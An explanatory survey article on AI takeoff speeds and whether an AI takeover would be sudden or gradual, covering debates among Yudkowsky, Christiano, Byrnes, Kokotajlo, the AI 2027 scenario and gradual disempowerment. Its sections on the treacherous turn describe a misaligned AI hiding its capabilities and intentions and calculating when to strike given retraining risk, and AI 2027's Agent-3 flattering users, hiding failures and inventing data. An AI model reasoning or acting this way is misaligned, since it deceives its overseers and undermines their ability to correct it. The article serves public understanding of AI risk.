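# Would an AI Takeover Be Gradual or Sudden, and Could Humanity Still Change Course?

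## What "gradual", "sudden" and "takeover" mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event or process in which decisive control over the future passes from humans to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It could come about by force, by deceit, or because people hand over work and decisions bit by bit. Some researchers expect that a takeover, if it happens, will be a single fast episode. Others expect a transfer over years or decades, with no single day on which anyone loses power. A third group thinks AI will change the world slowly and people will stay in charge throughout.

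The philosopher Adam Bales sets out the basic worry in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). AI systems are becoming more capable and more numerous, and people are using them in markets, armies and offices. Some of these systems will plausibly pursue goals. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so a system with goals has a reason to gather them. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that its goals match what its developers or users want, and researchers call a mismatch misalignment. Every step of this argument is open to doubt, and Bales himself guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Of the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Yann LeCun has called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously.

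Arguments over "gradual" and "sudden" often fail to distinguish how fast AI's abilities grow, how fast control passes from people to AI, and when the point of no return comes. The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer restore their control, whether or not they have noticed it. A forecast about one of these three does not settle the others. AI might improve very quickly while people lose control slowly, or it might improve slowly and take control in a week.

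### How fast AI improves

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI can do nearly all the mental work people do, and superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic division of takeoff speeds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Katja Grace summarised it for a reading group in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not exclude a slow one. Grace reconstructed his argument in ten steps and thought it did not hold. Speed matters because it determines which responses are possible. A three-day takeoff would be too short for any parliament to pass a law, while one lasting fifty years would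 span more than a dozen governments.

Later writers kept Bostrom's terms but changed their boundaries, so two people can agree on every date and still disagree about whether a takeoff was slow. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years. A five-year takeoff is therefore "moderate" for Bostrom and "slow" for them. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy looks mainly at an earlier period, from AI that is below human level but already hugely consequential to AI at human level, which is where Bostrom's takeoff begins.

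Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has long argued against Eliezer Yudkowsky's expectation of an abrupt jump, proposed a test in 2018 that is based only on world economic output and needs no definition of human-level AI. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles output in about 23 years. Suppose growth in five successive years is 10%, 15%, 25%, 40% and 100%. Output rises by about 121% in the first four years, so a four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling and the takeoff is slow. Now suppose growth is 3%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 100%. Output rises by only 49% before the year of 100% growth, so no four-year doubling comes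 first and the takeoff is fast. Both economies go from fairly ordinary growth to doubling in a single year within five years. The "slow" one is more disrupted in the early years, because AI is already doing more.

Christiano's test can be applied to other timescales (an eight-year doubling should precede a two-year one, and so on), so it can be checked against history. The research group AI Impacts did this in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), using estimates of world output over several thousand years. It found two apparent exceptions to the slow pattern. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. The other exception falls between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, where the records are sparse. A fast takeoff by this test would be the first exception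 in about five thousand years. This is a reason to expect a slow takeoff, but a weak one, because no economy in that period had machines that could do research.

A bigger difficulty is that the economy can lag well behind the technology. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this point by dividing output into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. In an invented example, AI starts at 0.1% of world output and that part grows fivefold every year, while the rest stays constant. Total output then grows by 0.4%, 2%, 10%, 44% and 154% in successive years. It more than doubles in the fifth year but rises by only 62% over the first four, so Christiano's test classes the takeoff as fast, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

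Adoption adds another delay. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten.

### What counts as a takeover

Bales uses "takeover" narrowly, to mean that AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. Human disempowerment is a broader concept and can happen without AI seizing power. For example, a small group of people might use AI to take power from everyone else, or AI might make the world so complicated that people can no longer understand it well enough to steer it.

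Bales also distinguishes three meanings of "disempowered". Domination is being subject to illegitimate power, which AI systems would have if they could make people do things without regard for those people's interests. A basketball coach also has power over the players, but it doesn't disempower them because they consent to it and it serves their interests. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and doing something that seems worthwhile. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, which could happen even if people were well fed and had friends and hobbies. Bales concludes that AI would need to be extremely powerful to bring about the most radical forms of disempowerment, and that the case for expecting such power is still speculative.

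Defining takeover as an active seizure of power leaves out the scenario that many defenders of the gradual view have in mind. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that requires no coordinated bid for power by AI. People are disempowered, in this sense, when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The paper distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment in the economy. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may even grow richer, but their share of economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be harder to notice, since economic growth and household incomes could still be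 high.

"Takeover" has to cover both AI seizing decisive control and humans handing it over, or gradual and sudden routes could not be compared. A takeover is sudden if control passes in one episode of days, weeks or perhaps months, and gradual if it passes in many small steps over years or longer. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). "Decisive" risks are abrupt, large-scale events that lead to extinction or cause an unrecoverable decline. "Accumulative" risks consist of smaller harms that build up until they cross a critical threshold. The build-up is gradual, but the final collapse may be sudden.

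A process that begins gradually does not have to stay gradual. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, shows societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People who see a loss of control coming may organise against it, and the resulting conflict could slow the process, reverse it or make it abrupt.

### When it becomes too late

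The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the point of no return matters more than any economic milestone. He describes it as the day we lose most of our ability to reduce the risk from AI, though he adds that the loss will probably take place over an extended period. This can happen long before AI visibly governs anything. Suppose a misaligned system has convinced a government that the safety tests worked. Ministers still sign the laws, but the last good chance to stop the system may have passed.

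Kokotajlo thinks this loss of control could well happen before world output speeds up. AI would cause both, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. To accelerate the whole world economy, companies must design new products, build factories and chip plants, and displace established firms. They also need AI that costs less than the workers it replaces. Gaining political power may require much less. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace office workers, but it could still plan strategy for a political faction. It might not even need to win office. It could neutralise the people who want to restrain it by supporting powerful humans who already find them paranoid, and its position would then improve with time.

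Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and the peoples they had overpowered could do little to change course. World output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth picked up in earnest only around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the comparison, which has no obvious counterpart to misalignment.

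One objection is that some extra growth ought to show up before a takeover, because there are far more ways to be useful in business than to take over the world. Kokotajlo replies that a noticeable acceleration might require AI to automate roughly 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI may also have the skills for a takeover. This is a guess about the order in which skills arrive, and Kokotajlo acknowledges that the arguments are not conclusive. The point of no return might coincide with faster growth or come years after it. The argument does establish the more modest point that an ordinary growth rate is poor evidence that people still have time.

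Kokotajlo would therefore judge the speed of takeoff by the state of the world in the run-up to the point of no return. The takeoff is slower the more there have been warning shots (harmful or alarming AI incidents, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act), the more people are worried, the more projects with differing systems share the lead, and the stranger life has already become. This test can give the opposite result to Christiano's. Kokotajlo imagines a government that gathers the country's big computing centres and builds an AGI costing $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents quickly, but too expensive to transform the economy until later. Economic output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff was slow by Christiano's test, even though control was lost before most people knew there was anything to fear.

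### Four combinations

Because ability and control run on different clocks, either speed of takeoff can go with either kind of takeover.

| | Sudden takeover | Gradual takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Fast takeoff** | An AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a week and seizes control before any government reacts. | Superintelligence arrives within months, but law and habit keep people in their posts, and they hand over decisions during the next twenty years. |
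| **Slow takeoff** | AI improves for twenty years and comes to run power grids and armies. In the middle of a war the systems stop obeying, and people lose control within days. | AI improves for decades, and firms, ministries and households pass it one task after another until human choices hardly matter. |

A fast takeoff with a gradual takeover is perhaps the oddest of these. A superintelligence that wanted power would have little reason to wait twenty years, so the example works best if the AI doesn't want power and people give up control for convenience or profit.

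A slow takeoff can end in a sudden takeover. Ability can rise smoothly while control shifts in one step, because an attempt to seize power either works or fails. Suppose a misaligned system can plan ahead, and its chance of winning a confrontation with humans rises by a few percentage points a year. While the odds are bad, an open attempt would only lead its operators to shut it down or retrain it, so it cooperates, and its behaviour looks much the same in year fifteen as in year five. Once the odds are good enough, whether through its steady progress or because of a war, its behaviour changes at once, even though its abilities grew no faster that year than before. Twenty years of good behaviour will also have encouraged people to put it in charge of more, which shortens the final step.

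The attacker also does not need an overwhelming lead at the start. Kokotajlo points out that Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and argues that a force with a moderate advantage can start small and grow as it wins. A system that moves too early and fails in public could prevent this. A slow takeoff leaves more time for such a failure and for people to respond, but it guarantees neither.

### Years or decades

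Many writers who call their scenario "gradual" or "slow" mean that it would take years, or at most one to two decades. For example, Alexander reports in *Davidson on takeoff speeds* that Davidson's model predicts AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. People had called this kind of forecast a slow takeoff, which Davidson considers a misnomer. Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is still very steep.

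Kokotajlo quotes Christiano as saying that a slow takeoff would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took the ninety years from 1760 to 1850, a slow takeoff would take only about eleven months to nine years.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra makes the same point about more recent debates in *Not all short timelines are created equal*. On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months of automating AI research. On the slow view, the feedback becomes strong only once AI also automates physical work such as making chips, but the world still comes to resemble science fiction "within a matter of years" of automated science. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes a version of this claim, that the world will be unrecognisable a few years after AI takes over AI research, as one that anyone who follows the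 subject will run into. Cotra suspects that the people who really do expect slow change are mostly those who are not worried about catastrophe. They expect no takeoff at all, and think that AI scientists would speed up research modestly or merely keep it from stagnating.

"Multi-decade" is therefore a much stronger claim than "not sudden". Evidence against a takeover in a single week does not count against one spread over five years. Anyone who predicts a thirty-year transfer of control has to explain what would slow AI's progress, its adoption or the growth of its control over decisions for that long.

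## The case for a sudden takeover

People who expect a sudden takeover usually make three claims. Getting from unimpressive AI to superintelligence may take very little research. Whoever gets there first may be strong enough to overpower everyone else. And a misaligned system has reason to behave well until it can win, so people would see little warning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended this view in 2008 against the economist Robin Hanson, who thought AI would spread gradually, as farming and industry had. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online debate, Yudkowsky expects world economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. He rejects the usual description of a fast takeoff, in which growth leaps from 3% to 3,000% a year. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the institute's president,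 made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that methods for controlling AI have to work on the first system able to kill everyone, and that success with weaker systems does not show that they will.

### How short the last step might be

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have very similar brains, but only humans build nuclear power plants. Natural selection favoured skill at chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, not nuclear engineering, but the resulting ability also worked for physics and metallurgy. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in a mind's design can make a huge difference to what it can do, and that AI developers may stumble on such a change.

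He also compares AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons and each generation is 0.999 times as large as the one before, less than one neutron is left after 10,000 generations. If each generation is 1.001 times as large, there are about 22 million. An engineer who had seen only the first reactor would have thought the design harmless. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, questions this comparison. AI has no equivalent of neutrons dying out, so the outcome depends on whether each discovery makes the next one quicker or the easy discoveries run out.

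Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, came to a similar conclusion in 2025 by another route. He does not think that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, will ever become superintelligent. He expects a different kind of AI, one that learns more like the brain does, to overtake them. The human cortex consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome. Yet this one design enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. He guesses that once researchers have it working well enough to do anything impressive, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of work away. That might take two years or no time at all.

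Byrnes thinks the step is so short because the new kind of AI would look useless for most of its development. LLMs became useful early because they imitate human writing, which contains much of human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, much as DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. Few people would pay attention to it until it could do something that LLMs can't, and by then most of the work would be done. Byrnes also expects a single gaming graphics card to be roughly enough to train it. Tens of thousands of groups could then build one, and governments that monitor only giant data centres would miss nearly all of them.

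Paul Christiano replies to Yudkowsky that people can nearly always build a slightly worse version of a powerful technology first, and that the worse version already changes the world. If some AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month and would have got there first. He expects AI to double the speed of AI research at some point, then perhaps double it again after six months, and again three months later. This would be extremely fast, but it would begin with AI that contributes about as much as human researchers do, and those researchers would notice.

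Christiano points out that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sees sales jump from almost nothing to millions. AI companies look hard for anything that makes their products more useful, so they are less likely to overlook such an easy gain. Alexander reports that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one third, and gave a lower figure for a jump as extreme as Yudkowsky's.

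Yudkowsky agrees that there are always precursors but denies that their effects are proportionate. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. Regulation can also keep useful precursors out of the economy, while an AI could seize power without approval. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes years. Yudkowsky thinks the world might end before regulators let most people buy a self-driving car.

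Christiano replies that big jumps happen mainly where few people are investing. DeepMind's AlphaGo leapt ahead of earlier Go programs because a large laboratory had entered a field of small projects. He argues that if companies spend trillions on AI, somebody will already have tried the profitable intermediate steps. Yudkowsky answers that even in a crowded field, the money may go to every approach except the one that works.

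Events since 2021 favour Christiano on one point. He predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and much faster programming well before any catastrophe. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes software engineers at the leading AI companies about twice as fast. Yudkowsky had not predicted this, though he had not ruled it out. The steady progress of LLMs is much weaker evidence about Byrnes's claim, which concerns a kind of AI that does not yet exist.

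Smooth progress also doesn't show when a dangerous ability will appear. Researchers measure language models by "perplexity", which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Alexander imagines perplexity falling by one point a year, with AI useless at 80 and able to take over the world at 79. The graph would be perfectly smooth, but nobody would have known in advance that AI would become dangerous at 79.

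Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on a test, because their theories predict much the same world until the very end. They eventually bet on mathematics, with Yudkowsky giving AI somewhat better odds than Christiano did of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is slight evidence for Yudkowsky because progress was faster than Christiano expected, but it doesn't show that the progress came in a jump.

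Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a version of Christiano's argument against Byrnes. He argued that a brain-like AI would first exist in an inefficient form that might need a thousand times as much computing as a brain to match top experts. A company with huge clusters of chips could run such a system, but nobody could run it in a basement. Greenblatt expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the new method with LLMs to get useful results earlier. And a simple core can still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but it took years of research to make them as good as they are.

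Byrnes replies that adding imitation would probably hold a brain-like system back. He compares LLMs to the old Go programs and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo, which overtook them. Greenblatt points out that, if the comparison holds, LLMs would do a large share of human work before the new AI arrived, and the world would not be as unprepared as Byrnes fears. Byrnes also asks what could slow progress for years once the core algorithm is known. Greenblatt suggests that making the algorithm efficient could take that long.

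The brain shows that an efficient learner is possible, but not how much work lies between the first useful version and the finished one. Byrnes says his figure of 0 to 30 person-years for that work is only a guess. Greenblatt's argument seems stronger, but even he estimates that the takeoff would take only about six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

### A lead big enough to win

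Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all opposition. The holder could be an AI system or the people who control one. Rapid progress makes such a lead easier to get. At the ordinary pace of research, a rival three months behind lacks three months' worth of progress, which may not matter much. But if AI has made the leader's research ten times faster during those three months, the rival lacks what would ordinarily be thirty months' worth of progress.

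Christiano hopes that well-behaved AI systems will leave a dangerous new one little to exploit. They could secure vulnerable computers, start profitable businesses and bid up the price of chips. Byrnes thinks this would work only if each generation of AI were barely better than the last. Even if moderately clever systems had been running everywhere for five years, a system equivalent to a million very fast geniuses would find opportunities they had missed, and could outbid or crush them.

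Christiano also argues that rivals would have armed themselves by then. If a company can raise some sum to build an AI that could take over the world, it would have been worth raising half that sum six months earlier to build one that brought enormous profits or a large military advantage. Yudkowsky answers that if the newer AI has improved itself rapidly, one from six months earlier might have nothing close to the same weapons. He adds that Christiano assumes every developer can control its most powerful system.

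A rival AI protects people only if it is on their side. If the leading companies use similar training methods, their systems may be misaligned in similar ways. Those systems might then gain more by cooperating than by defending their owners.

AI currently depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, which gives human defenders another advantage. An AI that killed everyone next week would soon stop running. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could get around this with very little preparation, especially if the world already had enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. In a more cautious version of the story, the AI waits until robots can run the economy. The takeover then comes after years of construction in plain sight rather than days after superintelligence, though people might welcome the robots and pay for them.

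### Why a misaligned system would wait

Bostrom calls an AI's switch from cooperation to attack the "treacherous turn". Yudkowsky explains it in terms of concealment. An AI that can hide only 95% of what its actions mean will do nothing suspicious, because the remaining 5% would give it away. Once it can hide everything, perhaps after only two more hours of progress, it is free to act. Its operators would see it go from obeying them to causing a catastrophe.

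Gradual progress can lead to such an abrupt change. Suppose an AI cares only about winning, and each year there is a 10% chance that its developer retrains or replaces it. If a takeover attempt has a 40% chance of success now and would have a 50% chance next year, waiting gives the AI a 45% chance (0.9 × 50%), so it waits. Later, its chances are improving more slowly, from 80% now to 85% in another year. Waiting would then give it only a 76.5% chance (0.9 × 85%), so it acts.

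The AI may also hide how capable it is. In Alexander's example, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to wait a year while pretending to be less intelligent than it is. To everyone else, AI progress would appear to have slowed just before the attack.

Waiting is no longer the best plan if the AI is likely enough to be replaced soon. In the same calculation, if the yearly chance of replacement is 30%, the AI has a 40% chance of success if it strikes at once but only 35% if it waits, so it would strike at once and probably fail. AI companies often replace their models within months, so a misaligned system might act too early and alert people to the danger, unless it expected its successors to share its goals.

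Clumsy deceivers would also probably come before skilled ones, but Yudkowsky thinks this would help very little. If an early system avoids actions that its operators would object to, they will probably take this as a sign that it is well behaved. If they do recognise the danger and stop, they won't know how to fix it, and somebody else will carry on. This is a pessimistic judgement about people that doesn't follow from anything about AI.

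Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's theory predicts "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand". An AI waiting for a chance to take over can behave exactly like a harmless one, so years of good behaviour cannot show which it is, and they don't support the theory either. Better evidence would have to come from looking inside the systems, or from tests in which an AI believes it could get away with misbehaving.

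### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, is a detailed scenario of how this might happen. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that many people talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The last column of the table compares the speed of OpenBrain's research on better algorithms with its speed without AI.

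| Date in the scenario | Event | Research speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain uses its model Agent-1 to automate coding. | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering. | 3 times |
| February 2027 | Chinese spies steal Agent-2. | – |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is better than the best human programmers. | 4 times |
| Mid-2027 | AI does most of OpenBrain's research, which leads to Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. | 10 times |
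| End of 2027 | AI is better than all humans at all tasks. | – |

Byrnes and *AI 2027* both expect a fast takeoff, but for nearly opposite reasons. Byrnes thinks the remaining research will be easy once someone has the right idea. In *AI 2027*, the research stays hard and takes millions of person-years of work, by Byrnes's estimate, but AI finishes it in months. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 top programmers at 30 times human speed. Other bottlenecks limit the overall speedup to a factor of four at that stage, before it rises to ten.

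In *AI 2027*, the problem of the waiting AI appears in April 2027. Agent-3 sometimes flatters its users, hides its failures and even invents data. OpenBrain trains it to be honest, and the researchers see fewer such incidents, but they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. They also can't read its reasoning, because it passes long lists of numbers back to itself, whereas today's models do much of their reasoning in words. A list can carry over a thousand times as much information as a word or part of a word, which carries about 17 bits. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if AI systems still reason mostly in plain English at that stage, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the outlook will be better.

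The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one in which OpenBrain slows down. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. The takeover is therefore slower than the takeoff, because AI becomes superintelligent within a year but people then spend two years or more putting it in charge of the economy before it attacks. The point of no return probably falls during those years, when most people would still think things were going well.

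The forecast dates have moved several times, both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median for the explosive phase had already slipped to 2028. A later revision, reported in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, put AI that can code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He counts coding as fully automated when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

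In mid-2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged that the real world was moving at about 70–90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75%, fully automated coding would arrive in mid-2027. The update counts the scenario's account of early 2026, when AI takes over much of the coding, as a success. It counts the account of mid-2026 as more of a miss, because the scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort, which does not seem to have happened. This is a good record so far, but the forecasts up to 2026 mostly extended existing trends. The leap to superintelligence comes in 2027, and *AI 2027* warns that its forecasts are much less certain from that point on and that the leap could be up to five times slower or faster.

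The update also made a very fast takeoff less likely in the forecasting model, because earlier versions had ignored the time a company needs to train a new AI model after it discovers a better method. Lifland still expects a faster takeoff than the forecasting model predicts, because the model leaves out the ways AI could speed up chip design and production.

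## The case for a gradual takeover

A gradual takeover requires only that AI does most jobs better or more cheaply than people, and that firms, governments and households keep choosing it. It could happen without an AI that hides its intentions or a company far ahead of its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment, and by October 2026 the mainstream press had covered the idea, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out that Kulveit and colleagues give no probability or timetable. They describe a mechanism, so the case for a gradual takeover depends on how strong that mechanism is.

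### Why institutions have served people

Governments, markets and cultures serve people imperfectly, but they could serve them much worse. One reason they don't is that people can vote, sue, strike and take their money elsewhere. Another reason, which Kulveit and colleagues stress, is that institutions need people. This applies even where nobody can vote. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and enough consent that most people obey the law without being watched. Religions and styles of music need people who pay attention to them and pass them on. Even a selfish king has some reason to look after his farmers, because if they starve he will soon have less to eat.

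David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 podcast interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Duvenaud thinks democracy spread mainly through competition, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. He calls himself an amateur in these subjects, and this is only one reading of the history. But if it is even partly right, people have some of their rights because their countries needed them, and AI could end that need.

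People would probably lose influence first in the economy. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut its rivals, which then have to copy it or lose customers. Workers lose their bargaining power along with their income, since a strike hurts only an employer who needs the strikers. Competition also pushes firms to give AI control over decisions. If an AI system can compare 10,000 suppliers in a minute, a manager who insists on approving every order makes the firm slower than its competitors, and the firm will eventually stop asking for the manager's approval.

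Wages could even fall below what a person needs to stay alive. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* bases this argument on essential inputs that are scarce and can't be increased quickly. Land is an obvious candidate. In a simple textbook model, output depends on labour and land, and labour receives 70% of income. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by a thousand while the amount of land stays the same, the wage for a given piece of work falls to about an eighth of its old level (1,000 to the power of −0.3 is about 0.13). Better technology could offset this, but it would have to make the whole economy about eight times as productive to keep wages where they were.

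Governments would also come to need people less. Once most tax revenue comes from AI companies, and AI does the paperwork and the policing, a government loses little if its citizens are unhappy or badly educated. Duvenaud expects politicians to gradually become mouthpieces for their AI advisers, which he thinks will at first make them better at representing voters. Voters who fear for their jobs will elect parties that promise to keep humans in charge, but those parties will find they can't slow automation without falling behind other countries.

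People without jobs would have plenty of time to protest, but Duvenaud thinks this would make things worse for them. Today most people have to go to work and can't block roads all day. If 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, he thinks a state that tolerated protest as it does now would collapse, so governments would restrict it. Governments would also have one less practical reason to let people move about freely. And if everyone lived on payments from a fixed public fund, more money for one group would mean less for the rest, so people would have a reason to want their neighbours silenced. Duvenaud concedes that they might instead work together to persuade the government to enlarge the fund.

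Until now, culture has had to keep its followers alive and productive. A belief that stops people from working or raising children tends to die out with the groups that hold it. If machines did the work, a society could adopt such a belief and its economy could still grow. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch. Duvenaud imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land, long after people have stopped working. The government or the wider economy comes to treat this as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could run millions of digital minds that seem more deserving.

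Losses in one of these areas would spread to the others. People who earn less have less to spend on newspapers, unions and election campaigns, so they have less influence over the law. Weaker laws let firms automate faster, and cultural admiration for AI makes these changes seem reasonable. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the tobacco industry, which used money from one market to influence politics and culture. But people who still have money and votes could also use them to protect their jobs and culture. Jedlička complains that their paper considers only feedback that makes the problem worse.

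### Oil states and offices

No country has yet lost control to AI, so Kulveit and colleagues look at cases where institutions stopped needing people for other reasons. Their best evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income from oil, gas or minerals instead of taxes on what citizens earn. Such a government needs engineers, foreign buyers and an army loyal enough to guard the wells, but it can manage without an educated and productive population. Many of these governments give their people little say in how they are governed.

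Citizens fare very differently from one oil state to another. Saudi Arabia and Qatar charge no income tax on wages and give their citizens generous public services, but those citizens have very little influence over the ruling families. In Equatorial Guinea, which became a major oil producer in the 1990s, the president's family grew rich while most people stayed poor. The Gulf states resemble relative disempowerment, and Equatorial Guinea is closer to absolute disempowerment. AI could have a stronger effect than oil, because oil money replaces only taxes, while AI could also replace soldiers and clerks.

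Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a well-established democracy when oil companies made their first big find there in 1969, and it still is. This suggests resource money does more to keep autocrats in power than to bring down healthy democracies. However, Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their country doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work mattered. The bigger problem with the evidence is that people are in charge of all these countries, so rentier states show how most people can lose their influence but not how the rulers could lose theirs too.

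The evidence about AI itself is much more modest. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where these companies used generative AI, workers tended to move from doing a task to supervising it. For example, some customer service workers stopped talking to customers and supervised a chatbot that did. Armstrong and Shah compare them to machinists, who used to operate a mill by hand and now oversee one that follows a computer program.

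A shift from doing work to supervising it would be expected early in a gradual loss of control, but autopilots brought the same shift in the 1950s, and pilots can still switch them off. It matters whether supervisors understand what the system is doing and can overrule it. The study found no consistent effect on the skills workers needed. Some tools helped beginners do the work of more experienced people, while others demanded at least as much expertise as before. Supervising meant solving interesting problems for some workers and checking tedious text for others. Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers have a lot of choice in how they use AI, which counts against the idea that competition forces every firm to use it the same way.

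That freedom may not last. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers carried out their interviews between 2023 and 2025. AI was much weaker then than it is now, and competition had had little time to hurt the firms that chose badly. Supervision can also become a formality. In an August 2026 position paper reported by EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warn that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention and, over time, lose the skills they need to supervise it.

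### A slow decline with a sudden end

Paul Christiano described a similar decline six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part of his story, machine learning is best at goals that someone can measure quickly, because it tries a huge number of strategies and keeps those that score well. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test thousands of messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good.

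Christiano expects AI to widen this gap throughout society. Companies would raise their profits, increasingly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints, partly by suppressing them. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they tried to use their money to change something, their advisers would only convince them that they had succeeded.

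In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people would for a while notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually the repairs would become too complicated for people to make without AI, which would again pursue something measurable. A country that slowed its use of AI would fall behind economically and militarily. Most people really would get richer for a time, and sensible observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano doubts there would be any single point at which most people agreed that things had gone badly wrong.

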